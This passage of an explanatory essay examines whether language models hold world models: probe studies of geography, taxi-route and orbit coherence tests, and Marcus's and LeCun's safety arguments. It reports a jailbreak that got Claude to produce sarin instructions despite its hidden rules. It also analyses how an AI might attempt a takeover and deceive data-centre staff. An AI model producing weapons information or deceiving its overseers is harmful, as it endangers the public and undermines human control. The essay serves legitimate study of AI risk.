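| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

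Larger models did better on every list. The New York list was the hardest, probably because most of its schools and bridges are obscure. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information is stored in a nearly linear form. Asking the model where a place was, rather than just giving it the name, also made little difference.

A probe might get these scores even if Llama-2 stored only yes-or-no facts, such as "is in France". The probe could multiply each country's yes-or-no feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every French town in the middle of France. The probe would then have learned where each country is, while Llama-2 stored only which country each place is in.

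To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on every country except one and then predicted places in the missing country. They measured error as the share of predictions that landed closer to the true location, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the probe was fitted on other places in the same country and 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest of the map but in the wrong spot. It seems that the model arranges countries relative to one another and the probe converts their positions to latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence because yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

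Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity tracks location or date, and tested whether some of them affect the model's predictions. They fixed one "time neuron" in the smallest model at various values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. This changed the decade the model rated most likely. They also ran the model on Wikipedia articles with each of two "space neurons" switched off in turn. Switching off one made the model much worse at predicting the codes that climatologists use for tropical climates. With the other off, the model often failed to predict "Europe" after phrases like "the highest mountain in".

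So these neurons affect what the model writes about places and dates. But none of these tests moved a city to a new location on the model's internal map and checked whether its answers changed to match, as Li's team had done with the discs in Othello.

### Cities in the Atlantic

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, announced on Twitter that language models are not "stochastic parrots". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues and describes systems that string likely words together without grasping their meaning. It is hard to see how such a system could outwit anybody, so the result removes one reason for complacency. The case for catastrophe also needs other evidence, such as evidence of plans or goals, which the result doesn't provide. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that their map belongs to a larger causal world model.

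Marcus had little doubt about the data but rejected the inference. In a 2023 reply, he argued that a model can contain something that correlates with location without representing location. The published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake no competent person would make. The idea was also not new. Researchers had extracted rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with older methods, which can detect without a large language model that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas.

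Gurnee and Tegmark wrote in their 2023 abstract that language models learn "literal world models". In the 2024 conference version, they wrote more cautiously of "basic ingredients of a world model".

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has written a book with Marcus, proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the map puts in the ocean and one that it puts in the right place. If the probe put Boston 1,000 miles out to sea, for example, Boston would be about 1,850 miles from Chicago on the map, instead of the actual 850 or so. A model that measured distances on the map would give the larger figure. Davis would bet "very long odds" that the model does not use the misplaced position, and he would take that as evidence that it does not use the map.

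An answer of 1,850 miles would be striking evidence that the model uses the map, but an answer of 850 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have read the distance somewhere. Asking about pairs of small towns would make that less likely. As *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, correct answers about places do not show how a model organises its knowledge.

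The bigger problem is that the mistake may lie in the probe. The researchers' map could put Boston in the sea even if the model's own coordinates place it correctly. With an *R*² of 0.91, the typical error is √(1 − 0.91), or 30%, of the standard deviation of the coordinates, and for places all over the globe that is easily enough to put a coastal city in the sea. The penalty on large weights also pulls predictions towards the average location, which for a North American city mostly means eastwards.

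Davis also objected that longitude on the map runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, as if the two ends did not meet. This, too, may say more about the probe. A place at 179° east and one at 179° west on the equator are only 2° apart, but the squared error that Gurnee and Tegmark minimised treats them as 358° apart. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, fitted probes to minimise the distance over the earth's surface instead:

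*d* = 2*r* · arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)],

where *r* is the earth's radius, φ is latitude and λ is longitude. With the squared error, their map of one model's activations had shown countries as shapeless blobs, with China and Japan running into each other. With the new measure, the countries came apart and the borders of China and the United States were vaguely visible.

### Whether models use the map when they answer

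Researchers can change a city's position on a model's internal map rather than wait to find a city the model has misplaced. Chen and colleagues did this with two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the activations for a city so that the probe's estimate of its location moved closer to the true coordinates or further away, then had the models name the city's country. Accuracy rose when the estimate moved closer and fell when it moved away, and the researchers concluded that language models use an internal model of space.

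*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that pushing cities away from their true positions strongly and statistically significantly reduced accuracy, but that the correct information did not help much. Chen and colleagues conjectured that this was because the model was already near its best. Disturbing the activations in almost any way could reduce accuracy, so the evidence would be more convincing if pushing Tokyo towards Paris made the model more likely to answer "France".

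*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this more specific kind of test, with objects instead of cities. The researchers shifted the model's internal representation of an object's position in a chosen direction, then asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the shift in all 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several words, but that cannot explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

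More recent work suggests that models use several partial representations of space. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on several kinds of spatial problem. Swapping activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the answers in the expected direction, so the spatial information affects the models' output. But the representations were fragile, differed between kinds of problem, and only weakly influenced the models' decisions.

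*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) comes closer to Davis's question about distances. The researchers compared prompts about a place "near" a city with prompts that gave a distance, such as two hundred miles from it, and swapped activations between them. In these preliminary results, swapping the activations for the number had a strong effect in the early layers, while swapping those for the words "miles from" had a weaker and more spread-out effect.

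Language models therefore probably use spatial representations for some answers, as would be expected if they contain what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call local world models. There is much less evidence for what Marcus and Davis were asking for, a single map that a model uses whenever geography comes up.

### The map that is already in the text

The strongest technical objection is that the map could come from how often place names appear together in text. Suppose a collection of travel writing mentions towns A and B together 90 times, B and C 90 times, and A and C only 30 times. If towns that appear together more often tend to be closer, B most likely lies between A and C. Repeating this for thousands of names produces a rough map without using any data on the towns' locations.

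Gurnee and Tegmark knew about this work and cite a study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. They replied that earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had also probed smaller language models and found limited geographic information. They took the better performance of the larger of these models as a sign that geography can be learned from patterns of co-occurrence (which words appear together).

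*World Properties without World Models* (2026) then tested the objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The researchers used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. Simple probes could also use these lists to predict the locations of places and the years people died. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a lot. Where the researchers could examine this advantage, it came mostly from getting the right country or century, not the finer order within it. When each list represented a specific Wikipedia entry, so that entries with the same name no longer shared a list, the embeddings predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama-2 did.

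*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. It finds that how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places. It proves that this leads to map-like representations in simple word-embedding models, and finds that its predictions also hold for larger language models.

Li and colleagues name Gurnee and Tegmark's map as a case where more work is needed to show that a world model was learned rather than already present in the input. That requirement is awkward to apply here because Llama-2 receives text, not a table of word counts. A weighted sum of the letters in "Fenway Park" can't give the location of a ballpark that the probe has never seen. The rough map exists only in the training text as a whole, so the network did have to learn it in the everyday sense. But the map doesn't show that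 the network has gone beyond surface statistics, because those statistics are enough to produce it.

A model can use a representation to answer questions even if that representation comes from word counts. The Othello experiments ruled out a statistical explanation by testing boards that no sequence of moves can reach. Davis's test suggests a similar experiment for geography. If researchers moved Boston to the middle of the Atlantic in a model's internal map, and its answers about distances, directions and time zones all changed to match, word counts would be an unlikely explanation, because almost nobody has written about Boston being there.

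### How a missing world model could make AI less safe

Marcus ended his reply to Gurnee and Tegmark by turning to safety, which he said was Tegmark's real concern. He doubted that hit-or-miss systems that use correlations instead of structured, inspectable facts would ever lead to safe AI. He developed the argument in June 2025 in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*.

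Marcus defines a world model as a lasting, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. An ant has one, since it keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. So does a chess program that stores the board position and updates it after every move. This definition requires more than a state representation, because a system can have one without reliably maintaining or consulting it. Marcus also doubts that an action model would be enough for human-level AI.

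Marcus's examples are mostly errors and broken rules. ChatGPT said that the actor Harry Shearer was British, although the first page of his Wikipedia entry gives his birthplace. ChatGPT also correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 attempted illegal moves too. Marcus thinks such systems repeat descriptions of the rules from their training text without building a model of the board, and he regards the Othello result as the only solid evidence to the contrary.

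These examples come from the models of mid-2025, and individual errors are a poor guide to what later models will do. In a 2022 exchange with Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists had quickly disappeared in newer versions of GPT. Marcus answered that the underlying problem remained. Alexander thought that people also have only messy patterns of thought, which approximate a world model when they work well. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

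The most serious example in the 2025 essay is the researcher Adam Gleave's report that a simple trick got Claude to produce page after page on making the nerve gas sarin. Developers give a chatbot hidden instructions before each conversation, and Claude's prohibited it from providing information that could help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Marcus argues that Claude cannot reliably enforce its instructions because it cannot connect their words to a model of biology or of the conversation it is having.

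That explanation goes beyond the evidence. A system with a better model of the conversation might recognise more disguised requests, but it would still have to refuse them. People who understand a rule still break it or get talked out of it. A better model of chemistry could make matters worse, because any harmful instructions the system gave would be more likely to work. Marcus's argument is stronger when applied to plain unreliability. If an AI system loses track of what is happening, giving it control over anything important is dangerous whatever its goals.

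In this way, a missing world model could contribute to a catastrophe without any AI trying to seize power. In an earlier essay on the chance of doom, Marcus distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, or about 80 million people today. He could not think of a realistic scenario for extinction but could think of many for catastrophe. In one, criminals use AI to shut down the American power grid to profit from a falling stock market, and the United States wrongly blames Russia and goes to war. He worried more about the overuse of mediocre AI, for example in military strategy, than about superintelligence.

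Marcus has since taken extinction somewhat more seriously. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025, he put the chance at about 3%, after calling it vanishingly unlikely two months earlier. He raised his estimate because he thought a powerful and reckless person, such as Elon Musk, might spread poorly controlled AI and robots around the world. The AI would not need to be very intelligent. In September 2026 he still rejected the prediction that AI might wipe out humanity by 2030, and complained that such talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. A month later he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

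Marcus's route to catastrophe depends on people connecting an unreliable system to weapons or infrastructure and not catching its mistakes in time. It does not require planning or awareness, which are two of the premises in Carlsmith's argument. Better world models could therefore make accidents less likely while making a deliberate takeover more feasible. The same trade-off applies to LeCun's version of the safety claim, that agents should be able to predict the results of their actions.

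The lack of a world model in Marcus's demanding sense would not rule out a takeover either. Alexander imagines alien archaeologists studying a future GPT that has killed everyone. They conclude that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar and never showed true intelligence. That system could still count as a planner by Carlsmith's behavioural standard.

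## The taxi-route network and the claim that AI is too shallow to be dangerous

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network has a coherent world model by checking whether its outputs fit one consistent set of places and rules. Unlike probes and interventions, this method doesn't examine the inside of the network. The paper mainly studied networks that give nearly flawless directions around Manhattan, but the directions did not fit any sensible street map. Some news coverage took this as a sign that AI understands nothing. If AI is that shallow, it might seem unable to threaten anyone, let alone humanity.

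### Directions without a map

The researchers used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. Then they trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT, to predict the next item in a route. One training set contained the shortest route for each trip. Another contained the shortest routes after the researchers had randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third contained random walks.

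The networks did very well on the usual measures. On trips they had never seen, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. Each network's top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. A linear probe could also recover the cab's current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases, so the networks represented the cab's location internally.

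### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that never makes a mistake about which next turns are legal must have the whole map right. But a system that is nearly always right may have no map at all. They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full.

Suppose a program picks one of the seven columns at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can have 1,001 different heights, only one of which is full. So (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of possible boards have no full column. On those boards, every move the program can make is legal, even though it keeps no record of the game.

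Exposing the program's errors requires looking more than one move ahead. If the first column has room for three more discs on one board and 300 on another, and the other columns are nearly empty on both, then the same next moves are legal on both boards. The difference appears only when someone plays the first column for the fourth time. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, but that sequence may be long. Othello-GPT's low rate of illegal moves is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than it appears, though this does not affect the evidence from interventions on its internal board.

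### Two tests of coherence

The compression test compares two different routes that bring a cab to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. They generate 30 continuations after the first route and check whether each is also allowed after the second. The network fails on that pair of routes if even one is not. Some turns are legal only for cars arriving from a particular direction, but the researchers treat such a junction as two separate intersections, so these restrictions can't explain a mismatch.

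The distinction test compares two different situations. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal in the first situation but not in the second, and let *D* be the set of continuations that the network allows in the first but not in the second. The network's recall is

|*B* ∩ *D*| / |*B*|,

the share of real differences that it picks up. Its precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of 0 because it allows everything everywhere.

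| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low compression scores are partly due to the strictness of the test, which fails a pair if the network treats even one of 30 continuations differently. The mismatches probably cluster, so the network handles some pairs well and others badly. If they were spread evenly, a network scoring 0.50 would treat about 97.7% of continuations alike (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5), and checking only 10 continuations per pair would raise its score to about 0.79. Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations makes little difference. For the shortest-route network, scores were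 worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

The other scores of the shortest-route network are also hard to interpret. A network that has learned efficient routes may well give less than 1% to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts that as if the street did not exist. The test routes also came from random walks, unlike anything this network saw in training. Its scores therefore do not show whether it lacks a map of the streets or just never needed most of one in training.

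Detours give a more practical measure. As each network generated a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its next turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Shortest | Shortest, with imitated traffic | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
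| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that a single forced turn almost always made the network fail. Judging by the size of the training set, the average shortest route has about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of replacement, only about 32% of such routes (1 − 0.99³⁸) contain a replaced turn, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points.

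The random-walk network, by contrast, performed well even when half its turns were replaced, despite failing half the compression tests. A poor compression score therefore does not always mean that a system is fragile. The network's near-perfect distinction scores were a better guide to its robustness. It was trained on almost 40 times as much data as the shortest-route network, which may have helped, but the traffic network was trained on about 14 times as much and did no better than the shortest-route network.

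Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from each network. Their method was lenient, adding a false street only when a route could not continue on the real ones. The random-walk network's map still had flyovers across other streets, and a street labelled "northwest" that headed east. The trips were chosen at random, which made them harder than usual, and about a fifth of this network's routes were invalid. But when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random errors by a network with an accurate map therefore don't fully explain the mistakes.

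### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests distinguish two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked similar. Kenneth Li's team had trained one on random games and the other on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues tested them, the random-game version scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves at random, 99% of the random-game version's games stayed legal, compared with 66% of the championship version's.

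Championship players avoid bad moves even when they are legal, so a network trained on their games encounters only part of what the rules allow. This network also had far fewer games to learn from. It still did well with probes and in counts of legal moves, so it has a world model by those tests but not by the compression test. The tic-tac-toe table is the reverse case, because it is coherent but contains no representation of the board.

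Vafa and colleagues tested language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The clue that A is in seat 2 leaves the same two possible arrangements as the clue that B is two seats away from C, so any further statement that is possible after one is possible after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21, and it detected only 56% of real differences between situations. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although they write in the paper's text that no model exceeded 40%.

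This test is also strict, because the researchers tried up to five further statements per pair. A model that gave matching verdicts on 73% of them would score only about 0.21. A 73% match rate is still poor for such a simple puzzle, since random yes-or-no answers would match half the time. But these models were current in 2024 and are far behind today's.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied planetary orbits instead of taxi routes. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², and this law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that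 predicts orbits as Kepler did would also learn something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On new systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of correct answers to predict the force on each planet. That sample should have been enough if the transformer already based its predictions on masses and distances, but its force predictions were poor.

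The researchers next had a program search for a formula that matched the network's forces in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, three of which ignored distance. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When a simple comparison program had direct access to the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. The strange formulas are probably what a formula-fitting program produces when the numbers follow no simple law, not theories of gravity hidden in the network.

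The 2025 study included another Othello test, in which the researchers assigned random labels to boards, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether sequences leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer trained on 20 million games did no better than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708), and it was worse at separating different boards. It tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. Even if it did not treat the board as the natural unit, what it had learned about the board was useful for more than predicting moves. After further training to say which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from scratch.

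Vafa and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small version of the orbit task. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that those values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the failure was in applying it to unlabelled numbers.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original network's failure to its set-up, in which Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate "word". The network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds in its internal map. Without a way to measure distances, the network could not compute a force that depends on them.

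Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It now fitted ellipses to the orbits. They then restricted how far back it could look. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws imply that

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − Δ*t*² · *GM* **r**(*t*)/‖**r**(*t*)‖³,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network computes the force. Networks with a short memory did develop representations of the force, while those with a long memory continued the ellipse.

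The long-memory network does have a world model, Kepler's, which is all it needs to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they can only test for a model they specify in advance, so a network that fails the test may have learned a different one. The failures also depend heavily on the training data and the network's design, so it is risky to generalize from them to AI as a whole.

### How the finding reached the public

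MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) brought the taxi result to a wide audience. The headline refers to generative AI in general, but the networks in the driving experiment were trained only on directions. MIT also reported that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk network did not fail in any ordinary sense. It quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets reduced accuracy to 67%. In the paper, the researchers replaced 1% of turns, and accuracy fell to 69%, or to 66% when they chose the turns the network rated least likely.

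Other outlets went further. PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI* answered the question of whether AI models understand anything with "a big, fat no". Christopher Mims, in a Wall Street Journal column reposted by the education-policy centre NEPC, compared today's AI to Rube Goldberg machines, which do simple jobs in absurdly complicated ways. He drew on Vafa's view that long lists of rules of thumb may explain why these systems struggle with tasks slightly outside their training. PYMNTS's *Experts Say AI’s Rapid Rise Masks Deep Flaws* used the study to question whether businesses can rely on AI.

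The conclusions in this coverage are about understanding and reliability, not catastrophe. In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport comes a little closer to discussing catastrophe, though he doesn't cite Vafa. He argues that a deployed language model cannot want things, plan or learn and has no updatable model of its world. He infers that it is not conscious, and adds that the technology carries risks that need "cool-headed responses". LeCun does dismiss the existential threat from today's language models, but not on the basis of these experiments.

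Vafa's claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. He says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the orbit study asked whether AI has so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether it can or will. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that every large AI laboratory was desperate to develop world models, partly to make AI more reliable. Even if today's systems were harmless because they lacked such models, that would be little reason to expect their successors to be harmless too.

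### From incoherent to harmless

The argument that shallow AI cannot be dangerous assumes that a system without a coherent world model will break down in unfamiliar situations, that this will prevent it from doing difficult, original work, and that only systems that can do such work are dangerous. Marcus, who worries about the overuse of mediocre AI, rejects the last assumption. But he told Marketplace in *large language models versus world models* (2025) that world models are key to artificial general intelligence, so someone who fears only a takeover by highly intelligent machines could still cite him as a reason not to worry yet.

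The detours give the argument its best support. An AI system that tried to take power would face people who cut off its access, change passwords and lie to it. These opponents would be forcing turns on it, and a system like the shortest-route network would fail at the first one. But 93% of the random-walk network's routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced with ones chosen to be as awkward as possible. Finding out which network a particular AI system resembles requires testing that system on the kind of task at issue. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI, and that AI systems perform extremely well until they fail, often unexpectedly.

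Results from 2026 count against the assumption about difficult work. On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, including a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as roughly *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999. Taken literally, this formula would save less than a single step for a billion samples. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes the old method as beaten only in a "VERY theoretical sense". The result matters because it showed that the *n* log *n* running time, unbeaten since the 1960s, was not a real limit.

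In November, OpenAI followed this with the full answer for a standard theoretical model of such calculations, a minimum of about *n* times the square root of log *n*. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that by then AI had also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

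OpenAI's proof establishes that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of physicists checked the proof, and an earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues says a large language model produced it. Later systems descended from sequence predictors were therefore able to do original work at the highest level, despite whatever the coherence tests measured in GPT-4.

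But these achievements do not show that the systems have coherent world models. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can reject any number of bad attempts, so a system may find a valid proof even if most of what it tries is wrong. Similarly, the shortest-route network might reach its destination despite its nonsensical map if it could keep testing routes on a correct map before driving. Mathematics is also unusual because everything relevant can be written down and nothing changes while the system works on a problem.

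Automatic checking may not be the whole explanation. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% of the 722 papers in the October release came with Lean code. By 12 November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That error rate is low if it holds up, but mathematicians had only begun to work through the papers.

The Yang–Mills case also shows that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain this limit in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. That result is good evidence that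 the construction captured the right theory and did not just satisfy the first test, but it is not evidence of how the system represents physics internally.

An AI system may be able to connect the ideas in a proof even when the text is disorganised. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's system solved. She describes the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" and complains of irrelevant citations. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model about one part of the proof, it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

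Aaronson takes the results as a reason to press AI companies to pace their progress and prevent a catastrophe for civilisation. He does not need to decide whether the systems have world models, because Carlsmith's premise about capability includes research ability. The proofs undermine the claim that such systems are too shallow to be dangerous, but they do not establish that the systems are dangerous, because they are not evidence about goals or affordances.

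How far this extends beyond mathematics depends partly on how easily a system can check its own attempts. Hacking is similar to theorem proving, since an attack on software either works or doesn't, and an agent can try thousands of variations on a private copy. An agent can't rehearse deceiving the people who run a data centre in the same way, and one failed attempt might give it away. An incoherent picture of people and institutions would be a much greater handicap in deception.

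## LeCun's design: a world model joined to fixed objectives

Yann LeCun agrees with critics of language models that these systems have no proper world model, and he wants to build AI that has one. Since 2022 he has promoted a design in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and picks the ones that best meet objectives fixed by its builders. AMI Labs, the start-up he now chairs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue this design, according to Brown University. When LeCun argues against fears of catastrophe, he says that today's AI is no threat because it lacks a world model and that future AI will be safe partly because it will have one.

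### Why LeCun does not fear language models

In slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, credited language models with fluency but only a limited world model, limited planning and limited reasoning. One of his arguments was that errors build up. If each word has a probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability

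(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-word answer 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it doesn't apply to a system that rereads its work and fixes mistakes. It is also hard to reconcile with the long formal proofs of 2026. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that in other fields, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction*, iNews24, in Korean).

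Another of his arguments compares a language model's training text with what a child sees. In his 2024 slides, a four-year-old had taken in 50 times as much data as a language model. In his April 2026 slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the child was only about 20% ahead, because the training text had grown and he had cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fibre carries from 10 bytes a second to one. The difference in quantity therefore now gives his argument almost no support. Video still contains information about the physical world that text does not, which may well explain why AI can win mathematics competitions but, as LeCun often points out, can't clear the dinner table.

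LeCun's conclusion about extinction has not changed. He told Forlini in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and said the recent incidents with rogue agents were entirely preventable. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not clever enough to control people. He also argued that no superhuman system will appear overnight because AI improves gradually in many areas, a reason unrelated to world models.

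It isn't clear which systems his criticism still covers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he says that a "pure" language model cannot search for an answer. He considers it a primitive form of search when a system generates many candidate answers and a second network chooses the best one, but he no longer counts such a system as a pure language model. When Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked in July 2025 whether language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, LeCun replied that something would, but that by then we wouldn't be able to call it a language model (transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He could be right about pure language models, but that offers little reassurance if companies are deploying other kinds of systems.

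In the same conversation, LeCun also said he had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in pretty much all domains, possibly within a decade. He therefore bases his argument that those machines would be safe on their design rather than on limits to their abilities.

### How the design works

In the 2026 interview, LeCun uses "world model" to mean an action model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A state representation, such as the board inside Othello-GPT, only records the current state. LeCun also distinguishes models that predict how the world will change if nobody intervenes. The network that predicted planetary orbits was one of these, since it had no input for actions.

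LeCun draws the same contrast between two kinds of agent. The first goes straight from a state to an action and has no way to imagine what the action will do. He puts agents based on language models in this group, although researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks. The second kind predicts the outcomes of several possible actions before it chooses. It works in five steps:

1. A perception module turns camera images or other data into an abstract description of the current state, *s*₀.
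2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on.
3. The action model, *M*, predicts the state that follows each action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, with lower scores for better ones.
5. The planner changes the proposed actions and repeats the process until it finds the cheapest sequence it can, and the system then acts.

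Guardrails are additional cost terms. If *C* is the cost of failing at the task and *G* is the guardrail cost, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

*C*(*s*_T) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*_T),

where *s*_T is the final state. The task cost depends on where the plan ends, while the guardrails apply at every step, so a robot cannot make up for hitting somebody on the way by arriving on time.

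With three possible actions at each of 20 steps, the planner has about 3.5 billion sequences to search. LeCun would prefer a differentiable action model, meaning that one can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the cost. The planner can then improve a sequence bit by bit instead of trying every possibility. Engineers have used this approach, called model predictive control, for decades, and LeCun traces the mathematics to 1962. They usually wrote the model by hand, whereas he wants the system to learn it from video and other sensor data.

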